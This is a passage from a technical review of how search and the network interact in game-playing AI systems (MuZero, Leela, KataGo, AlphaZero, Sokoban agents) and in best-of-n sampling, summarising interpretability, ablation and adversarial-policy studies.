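MAV's controller does less than AlphaZero's because the language model, rather than the rules of chess, supplies each new position. On randomly generated boards that no normal game would reach, the model still wrote the correct next position in 99.6% of cases. If the output breaks the required format, the controller gives that branch a value of minus infinity, so the search avoids it. This check would miss a wrong position in the right format, but the positions are ordinary text, so anyone can compare them with the rules afterwards, which is impossible with MuZero's hidden states.

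The controller also calculates the priors from MAV's value estimates, giving nearly all the probability to the five moves MAV rates highest. If MAV overrates a move, the error can raise both the move's prior and the value of the position where it is available. In AlphaZero, priors and values are separate outputs of the network, so an error in one need not appear in the other.

The gain from search varied between games. Schultz and colleagues rated the agents on a separate scale for each game. They set zero to a basic MCTS agent with no network, which ran 100 simulations, gave all moves equal prior probability and evaluated positions by random play to the end of the game. The table uses MAV with max scoring as the baseline because it is the only version without search they report for Connect Four and Hex.

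| Game | MAV alone (basic MCTS = 0) | Gain from 100 simulations | Gain from 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1317 | 118 | 275 |
| Chess960 (shuffled starting pieces) | 1213 | 164 | 293 |
| Connect Four | 98 | 244 | 347 |
| Hex | 713 | 171 | 335 |

In Connect Four, MAV alone was only 98 points better than a search without a network, and adding search to MAV helped a lot. In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, MAV alone was far stronger than the search without a network, and adding MCTS produced gains closer to those in chess. Schultz and colleagues suspect that the complexity of the games explains the difference. The training data could also matter, since MAV learned from 3.1 billion chess positions, 126 million Hex positions and 22 million Connect Four positions.

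The gains in the table are also slightly larger than the gains from search alone, because all the agents with search used mean scoring, and in chess switching from max to mean scoring added 50 points by itself. In Hex, moreover, an ordinary game engine supplied the rules, because MAV had not learned to track positions well enough.

For the third version, the researchers trained MAV further on data in which 40% of the examples were search trees written as text. The prompt now specifies the tree's depth and width. The model lists the most promising moves, writes the position after each, evaluates the replies, carries the best results back up the tree by minimax and outputs a move. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After following its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

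Playing strength rose as the trees grew, up to a width of four moves and a depth of two. These results are not exactly comparable to those for MCTS, because the researchers stopped the games once one side was clearly winning. The model had not learned from the written trees to find the quickest win, and it sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

### What changes for interpretation

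When the search is in code, the code computes the move from the visit counts. When the network writes both the tree and the final move, nothing forces the move to follow from the tree. Schultz and colleagues found that the model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, but a tree can have the right shape without influencing the move. They also mention earlier work in which language models did better on some problems merely because they produced more text, even if it was meaningless filler. Larger trees might help for the same reason.

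A substitution test could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could change one value in the written tree so that minimax would select a different move, then let the model continue from there. If the model still chose the original move, the tree would be a poor explanation of its choice.

Ruoss and colleagues' transformer doesn't produce a search tree that researchers could edit. It learned from the results of a search, but it could predict those results without searching, for example by recognising patterns that usually go with a good score. To find out how it predicts them, researchers would have to examine its activations with tools like probes and patching.

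The network in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, called DiffuSearch, falls between these cases. It predicts its next move along with the positions and moves that should follow. It starts with noise in place of the whole sequence and revises the sequence 20 times, so a predicted later position can affect the choice of the first move. DiffuSearch reached a rating of 1728 when trained on 10,000 games, compared with 1186 for a similar network that used MCTS with 100 simulations. With 100,000 games, the ratings were 1995 and 1469.

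The search that DiffuSearch beat was weak. With 100,000 training games, the ordinary network was rated 1467 without MCTS, and 100 simulations added only two points. The value network that guided the search was rated just 1078 when it chose moves alone. The experiment shows that predicting the future can beat a search with poor evaluations, but not how DiffuSearch would fare against a search with evaluations as good as Leela's.

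The training experiments cast doubt on the word "search" as well. The researchers measured how often the network chose the same move as Stockfish after training on different kinds of future:

| Future shown in training | Agreement with Stockfish |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and random positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves with the correct resulting positions | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves with the correct resulting positions | 41.3% |

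DiffuSearch got almost all of the improvement from training on futures in which both sides moved at random. If it chose its move by working out the best replies, it should need examples of good replies. It may instead have learned how moves change the board, which may help it judge the current position. The fourth move in its predicted futures was also legal only about half the time, although more training data improved its predictions considerably.

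Moving search into the network makes the basic substitution test harder too. A researcher can switch off MCTS without changing the network's parameters, but can't remove DiffuSearch's search in the same way. To change how far ahead DiffuSearch predicts, the researchers mostly trained separate networks, which may differ in many other ways. They could vary the number of revisions within one network, but this affected accuracy less than the number of layers did. Much of the relevant computation therefore probably happens within a single forward pass and isn't visible in the intermediate predictions.

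### What search does during training

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of search during training from its effect on the finished agent. They used MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robots and 9×9 Go. In MuZero, search produces the targets that the policy prior learns to imitate. It also chooses the agent's actions, both during training, where they determine what experience the network learns from, and when the finished agent is tested. The researchers switched these uses on one at a time. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and the full agent 100%.

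| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (targets from looking one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

An agent that trained with search but acted without it kept about nine tenths of the full agent's performance. Search at test time strongly improved performance on only two tasks, 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright. The search during training could often be shallow. Even in Sokoban and Go, looking two steps ahead was enough to train a reasonably good prior.

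More search sometimes hurt performance. When the researchers gave trained agents 625 simulations per action instead of their usual 10 to 50, the median score on the seven tasks other than Go fell by 4.7 percentage points.

These results suggest that, for many tasks, explaining the policy prior would explain most of what the agent does. But the agents were tested on the same tasks they were trained on, and a prior trained extensively on a task may leave little for search to correct. When Hamrick and colleagues tested agents on unfamiliar mazes, search with an accurate simulator helped somewhat, but the agents still performed well below the level they would have reached by training on those mazes.

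They also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior. Scores fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator in place of MuZero's learned model. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action and pick the one with the highest value, but doing so scored substantially worse than following the prior without search. The value estimates seem to be least reliable after actions the agent rarely takes, which MCTS normally avoids because their priors are low.

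In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of weakness in the model that MuZero uses in place of the rules. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence would actually bring. The model's errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The errors also grew as the model predicted further ahead, even for the agent's usual behaviour.

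Next, they ran MCTS with the learned model but gave every action the same prior. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. Search without the learned prior worked to some extent in pole balancing and failed completely in landing and Breakout. With the learned prior restored, a large enough search did better than the prior alone in pole balancing and landing, but not in Breakout. Measurements in pole balancing showed that the prior kept the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model's predictions were more accurate. This helps explain why search worked better with the prior.

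This complicates testing a prior by replacing it with an even one. In AlphaZero, an even prior changes which positions the search explores, but the rules still generate those positions correctly. In MuZero, an even prior also makes the simulated futures less accurate. If the agent then plays badly, the cause may be the loss of good suggestions, the worse predictions, or both.

### A fault that search does not repair

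Knowing the exact rules of a game doesn't protect an agent from errors in its value estimate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained opponents solely to beat it. These opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters.

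The first attacker tricked the network into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used a search of just eight visits, but rose to 88% when the attacker simulated that search exactly instead of assuming that KataGo played straight from its prior. The researchers then added a rule to the controller that prohibited KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

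They trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With the passing rule removed, the attacker still won 1,000 of 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 973 of 1,000 against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so the rule was not responsible for its success.

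The attacker is a weak Go player that loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. It beats KataGo by exploiting one particular error. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to do the same by studying the attacker's games, and then won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

Larger searches helped KataGo, but slowly. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

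The network probably misjudges nearly every position that contains such a ring, so the positions share the same error and averaging in MCTS can't remove it. A line of play that reaches the capture would expose the mistake, but the stones may be beyond saving by the time the search gives such lines enough weight. Removing the search barely changes the result of these losses, so the explanation has to come mainly from the network.

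Wang and colleagues began to locate the fault in KataGo's network. They compared its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate grids of activations covering the board) differed sharply. A later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions showed changes in the same channels. This suggests that these channels are involved in the fault, though the comparison doesn't establish what they compute.

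KataGo's developers had begun that training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. After the researchers trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the new network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games against it with 100,000 visits. The attacker still won by capturing a ring, but set it up slightly differently.

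## What has been found inside game-playing networks

Ruoss and colleagues' results left open whether their chess transformer looks ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) answered part of that question with experiments on Leela's network, reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off Leela's tree search and studied its policy network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for a particular square.

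Here a "move" means one turn by one player. The first move is the one the network has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the first player's follow-up.

### Future moves in Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move, and kept those whose best line runs to at least three moves. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also discarded the ones the full network got wrong, because the researchers would not have known which future moves to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles. The selection favoured sacrifices, with the opponent's reply landing on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before the filtering.

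In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should hold some information about the rook move, perhaps in its representation of the h4 square.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted copy that differed in one small detail, such as an added or missing piece. They chose details that greatly changed the strong network's output but hardly affected the weak network's, so that the difference would matter mainly to whatever the strong network does beyond simple heuristics. They then ran the strong network on the original puzzle, replaced its activations with those from the corrupted copy, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. Log odds are the natural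 logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability.

At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The changed square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's destination mattered most in late layers. Information about the follow-up therefore seems to move across the board to the first move's destination, where the network settles the immediate move. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, and the researchers are unsure why.

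Leela's network, a transformer, moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights, and each weight sets how much information one square takes from another. The network has about 1.5 million such weights. In the twelfth head of layer 12, the weight that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination was often large. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

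Other heads appear to work out what a piece could do after it moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's new square. Such interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

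The last piece of evidence is a probe that, given the first move's destination, scores every square as a possible destination for the third move. It picked the correct square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% when the researchers trained it on a network with random parameters. The patching and ablation results show that the network's output also depends on this information.

These results are strong evidence that the network computes something about the move it will make after its next one. They do not show what algorithm it uses, and they cover only difficult positions that the network solves. They also apply only to the policy prior, because Jenner and colleagues did not run the tree search. In the full engine, such a prior would direct the search towards a sacrifice before the search had examined any replies.

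### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle, but a search compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on longer lines and then on pairs of competing lines.

Patching the destination of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of five-move puzzle. For the seventh move, the player's fourth, Cruz trained probes on 2,200 longer puzzles. The probes' accuracy was low but better than on a random network, so seven moves is probably close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

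The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The attention head Jenner and colleagues singled out matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first piece moved to and the follow-up lands elsewhere. The head also responds to this pattern later in the line, which suggests one general mechanism rather than a separate one for each depth. It matters more when the line ends in checkmate. When the first three moves all land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. "Leela looks ahead" therefore summarizes several mechanisms, and researchers have traced the ones for sacrifices best.

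To study alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Corrupting the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Corrupting a later move should not have had this effect if the network judged the two first moves only by how they look on the current board. However, Cruz says we cannot tell from these results whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

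That distinction matters less for predicting the engine than it may seem, because Leela's tree search is programmed to compare lines of play whether or not the network does. But if the network compares lines too, the prior used by the search already reflects a small, unrecorded comparison that can't be recovered from the visit counts.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in the next two studies have no tree search. Their controller feeds the current board to the network and carries out the action the network outputs, so any planning has to happen inside the network.

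The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps activations from one step of the game to the next. It has three main layers and runs them three times before each action. It learned by trial and error, and nobody gave it a model of the game's rules to search with.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. When plotted on the board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes change when one turns out to be blocked.

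To test whether these routes guide the agent, the researchers built levels with a short and a long path to the same goal. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short path and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. Intervening on the third layer made the agent walk the long path in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

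Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the agent's plan in individual channels of its network. For instance, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. They identified 59 such path channels. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the agent's solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

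The researchers could also read part of the planning method from the network's parameters. Small grids of weights extend a route one square at a time, and favour continuing straight over turning. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. The researchers used this knowledge to control the agent. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

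Because the controller does so little here, explaining the network comes close to explaining the agent. The controller still determines how long the network runs before the agent acts. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the routes read by the probes predicted its later behavior more accurately. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing such a network the first board ten times raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

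### Right moves that the last layer drops

The Leela experiments so far used puzzles that the network solves, which leaves open whether look-ahead determines the network's output or is only one influence on it. Sandmann and colleagues therefore studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong.

Researchers used the logit lens to read a provisional move from every layer of Leela's network. The usual method doesn't work because the network rescales its activations after each layer, so they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and kept the rescaling.

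The provisional moves make sense as chess. In one mate-in-two position, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a queen check that would lose the queen, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. The full network then gives the correct knight sacrifice a probability of 87.6%. The researchers measured how well each layer plays by running a tournament between the layers. The rating rises from 351 at the input to 993 at layer 5, then only to 1117 by layer 11. The next-to-last layer reaches 1670 and the full network 2268, so the last layer adds about 600 points in ordinary play.

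On some puzzles, however, a middle layer ranks the right move first and the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They applied essentially the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the right first move is played. The network can therefore follow the winning line once it has begun. This left the 8,648 forgotten puzzles described earlier and 23,601 puzzles that passed the common filters and that the network solves. The logit lens showed the same kind of forgetting in several other Leela networks.

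Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters begin with a check. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

The researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. Patching again showed information moving from the third move's destination to the first move's, and zeroing the single attention weight again had an outsized effect. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. The network was still looking ahead, although the causal effects were somewhat smaller.

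It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the right move in the middle layers. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the next-to-last layer ranked the right move first. Zeroing the one attention weight displaced the right move in 29.9% of them, while zeroing all the others in that head displaced it in 9.8%. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates because the information can take other paths, but a middle layer may still have solved some of the puzzles by a simpler method.

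### A late shift towards safe play

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move loses first place only in the last layer's final component, a feed-forward block that processes each square separately.

To find out what the late layers favour, the researchers used measures of king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with a handwritten evaluation. For each layer, they calculated how much its provisional policy would change a measure on average:

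Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c(s) and c(s′) are the measure's values before and after the move. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

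This shift coincides with the lost solutions but might not cause them, so Sandmann and colleagues tried to reverse it. They calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at the next-to-last layer. They chose the layer and the strength of the push using a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles. The push recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that collection.

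On the separate collection, the same push led the network to solve 519 more puzzles and fail 129 that it had solved before. Pushing in random directions had much less effect. The researchers also checked whether their measures only tracked captures, checks and sacrifices, which are common in puzzle solutions. Measures that tracked such moves more strongly tended to steer the network better, but three of the four safety measures worked better than that tendency would predict.

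The case for a learned preference for safe play is therefore good, but the 71.7% figure probably overstates how much of the effect comes from releasing blocked solutions. In the separate collection, the push also led the network to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. For those puzzles, it can't have uncovered an answer that some layer already ranked first. It may instead have made the network more aggressive, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often aggressive. Sandmann and colleagues do not describe how the last layer implements the preference, and they tested its causal role in only one network.

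### The same puzzles with the search switched on

To connect these findings to the full engine, Sandmann and colleagues ran two kinds of search on the forgotten and solved puzzles. They used one to find what the network would have been trained to output, and the other to find which move the engine would play.

For the training question, the researchers used the settings that had generated the network's training data. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits on the forgotten puzzles:

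| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of visits on the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Right move received the most visits | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Median probability from the final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Median probability from the next-to-last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Next-to-last layer closer to the visit counts than the final layer | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The error therefore lies in the network, not in the visit counts it was trained to match. The last layer moves the policy further from those counts on most forgotten puzzles and closer to them on nearly all solved ones. This would happen if the last layer applied a preference that is usually right.

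The search finds the right move because it evaluates positions one move ahead. At the start of a forgotten puzzle, the network estimates the player's winning chance at 21.6% on average. After the right move, the estimate rises to 75.6%. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network rates the position after the right move above the position after the move its policy favors. The policy and the value estimate don't contradict each other, since they apply to different positions. The low starting estimate is also consistent with the policy's mistake, because averaging the values after all legal moves, weighted by the policy's probability for each move, gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The network seems to estimate how the game would go if its own policy chose the next move.

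The search has to try the sacrifice before this high value can affect the choice of move. The training search tries every legal first move at least once, because it treats an untried move as a certain win. Leela's default settings for actual play give untried moves a lower starting value, so the search can take longer to try a move with a low prior.

To test how the engine plays, the researchers used these default settings and limited the search to between 1 and 2,048 positions. They tested the ordinary engine and the rebuilt version, which took its priors from the next-to-last layer but its value estimates from the full network. An engine scored a point if it played the right first move.

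| Positions searched | Forgotten: ordinary engine | Forgotten: next-to-last-layer priors | Solved: ordinary engine | Solved: next-to-last-layer priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

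The ordinary engine's 0% and 100% in the first row follow from how the researchers chose the puzzles. As its search grows from eight to 128 positions, each fourfold increase cuts the number of forgotten puzzles left unsolved by more than half.

Because of the last layer, the engine needs more search to recover these solutions. With priors from the next-to-last layer, it solves 75.3% of the forgotten puzzles by searching eight positions. The ordinary engine solves fewer than that with eight positions and slightly more with 32. The gap between the two engines closes with further search. The altered engine used the substitute priors throughout the search tree, not just at the root, so the comparison also includes the last layer's effect on which replies the search explores.

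Removing the last layer's priors has the opposite effect on the solved puzzles, but a short search eliminates almost all of it. The engine loses 23.3% of these puzzles when it searches one position and only 1.4% when it searches eight. A prior that is better for playing without search can therefore be worse for guiding a search. Across both groups of puzzles, the ordinary engine solves about 1,700 more than the altered engine when each searches one position, but about 1,500 fewer when each searches eight.

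In ordinary games without search, Leela's last layer added some 600 rating points, so the comparison doesn't make that layer a defect. The search experiments used only puzzles, which contain far more winning sacrifices than ordinary games do, so those experiments can't show which priors would win more games when Leela searches.

The ordinary engine never found the right move in 71 of the forgotten puzzles at any of the six search sizes, and the altered engine never found it in 38. Failures of the training search suggest a possible cause. That search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, though Stockfish confirmed that the move wins in all of them. In most of the 49, the network's value estimate rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave the move few visits. A preference for safe moves in the policy would not explain these errors in the value estimate.

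If the engine plays instantly, the last layer's bias toward safe play accounts for much of the error on forgotten puzzles. If it searches a few dozen positions, the same bias explains why it sometimes stops before finding the sacrifice. To explain why a longer search finds it, a researcher would have to study how the network estimates values, which the look-ahead and steering experiments did not do. Sandmann and colleagues add that a model deployed without search would have nothing to correct such an override.

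### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In an earlier paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used the same handwritten Stockfish measures to examine AlphaZero's values as well as its policy. They asked whether a network that had never seen a human game represents ideas that human players use. These ideas ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (a pawn with no enemy pawns able to stop it), to mobility, king safety and a complete evaluation of the position.

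Researchers trained a probe for each of many human concepts at every block of AlphaZero's network and at many stages of training. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the raw board, which suggests the network had computed something relevant to them. The predictions were usually incomplete, so the network's version of a concept may differ from the human one. Many concepts became predictable from the activations at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run followed much the same course.

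The researchers also tried to predict the network's value estimate from the concepts. Early in training, the main predictor was material, the total worth of the pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. These results are relevant to the full agent because its search uses the value estimates. However, the analysis describes tendencies over many positions, so it can't establish that king safety raised the value of a particular position in a particular search tree.

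McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They also note that AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level when its network and search work together. Finding human concepts in the network therefore doesn't show that those concepts make the agent superhuman.

### Using the search to find new concepts

A probe tests for a concept chosen in advance, such as king safety, so it can't find concepts that nobody thought to test for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have, and used the search tree to find them. They argue that a method for explaining AlphaZero should draw on both the network and the search, because both affect which move it chooses.

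From a given position, they took the line of play that the search judged best and compared it with lines that had lower values or fewer visits. If AlphaZero preferred the best line for a reason, some property might be more present along that line than along the others. The researchers looked for this property as a direction *v* in the network's activations that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every depth, where z⁺ is the network's activations at a position in the preferred line and z⁻ those at the matching position in a rejected line. Among all such directions they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which keeps irrelevant activations out. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

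The optimisation was first tested on concepts that people had already labelled. With activations read from the main body of the network, the inequality held on positions the optimisation had not used in 99% of cases for concepts about which pieces were on the board, about 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's measures. Strengthening a labelled concept in the activations also made AlphaZero's moves reflect it more.

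Searching for unlabelled concepts produces many directions that are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. One was to test whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions showing the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

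The other filter was for novelty. The researchers collected the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the AlphaZero activations than from the human ones, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes this filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a human player may still have had the idea.

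Four leading grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried more positions. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood such plans, though four players are too few to show how easily others would learn them.

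Schut and colleagues' method connects a direction inside the network to a preference of the full agent, which probing the network on isolated positions can't do. The connection is still a correlation, so a direction that separates preferred lines from rejected ones may reflect the reason for the preference or only something that tends to accompany it. The teaching results show that the example positions help people and networks predict AlphaZero's moves. To show that a new concept causes those moves, a researcher would have to change it in the network, run the search again, and see whether the agent chose a different line.

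## Best-of-n sampling and the selector that picks the answer

In best-of-n sampling, the network generates n answers and the selector keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike tree search, best-of-n sampling doesn't use its scores to decide what to look at next, so we can work out exactly how the selector changes the agent's output.

### What selection does to the output

Suppose the network can give so many different answers that it almost never repeats one, and no two get the same score. Take one possible answer, and let F be the share of the network's samples that score lower. The agent returns this answer if one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability F^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the one that produces it, so selection multiplies the answer's original probability by

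n · F^(n−1)

With n = 100, the best possible answer is 100 times as likely to be returned as with a single sample, and an answer that beats 99% of samples is 37 times as likely. Only about the top 4.5% of answers become more likely, and the probability of returning a median answer falls almost to zero. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive this multiplier as a special case of a formula that also covers repeated answers. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) points out that only the ranking of the scores matters, so a selector that rates the winner slightly above the rest has the same effect as one that rates it far above them.

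Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample from the network. With 100 samples, an answer that the network gives once in a million tries will be the final output at most once in 10,000 runs, even if the selector always picks it when it appears.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured departure from the prior in tree search, also measures how far selection moves the agent from its network. It is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the answers the agent returns. The factor n contributes log n. The logarithm of F averages −1/n for returned answers, so the factor F^(n−1) contributes −(n−1)/n. The total is

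log n − (n−1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 3.6 for 100 samples and 8.2 for 10,000. These values are only upper bounds, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, though many earlier papers treated the formula as exact. It is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one, so that repeats are rare. If the network has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula therefore suits long free-form text much better than multiple-choice questions.

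### One network, three selectors

Suppose some trait, such as a flattering opening line, appears in 1% of a network's samples, and the controller draws 100 samples per prompt. If the selector always ranks answers with the trait first, the agent returns one whenever at least one sample has it, which happens about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). If the selector's ranking is independent of the trait, 1% of outputs have it. If the selector always ranks answers with the trait last, the agent returns one only when all 100 samples have it, which almost never happens.

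The network is identical in all three cases, so no one could tell from its activations which of the three agents it belongs to. But if further training halved the trait's rate to 0.5%, the selector that prefers the trait would return an output with it 39% of the time instead of 63%. If the rate fell to zero, no selector could return an output with the trait.

Someone who sees the trait in an output may want to know why the network could produce it, or why the agent returned this answer and not another. Probes, patching and steering address the first question. For example, a researcher might ablate a component, draw a few thousand samples and check whether the trait still appears in 1% of them.

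To find out why the agent returned a particular answer, a researcher needs the rejected answers and all the scores. They can then run a different selector on the same pool, or remove a trait from the winning answer and rescore it to see whether it still wins. If the selector is a set of software tests, the researcher can read its code to explain the scores. If it is a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, the researcher has to apply probes and patching to that network too. The agent's network wrote the returned answer before the selection took place, so any reasoning in the text can explain the answer but not why the selector chose it.

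### Producing a right answer and picking it

*Coverage* is the share of problems with at least one right answer among n samples. More samples can only raise it. But the agent has to return a single answer, and the selector may pick a wrong answer even when a right one is among the samples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the success rate after selection.

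Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why the gap can widen when the selector is a vote. With enough samples, a vote picks the network's most common answer. Suppose a network gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other wrong answers the rest of the time. Twenty samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but drawing more makes the vote more likely to pick the common wrong one.

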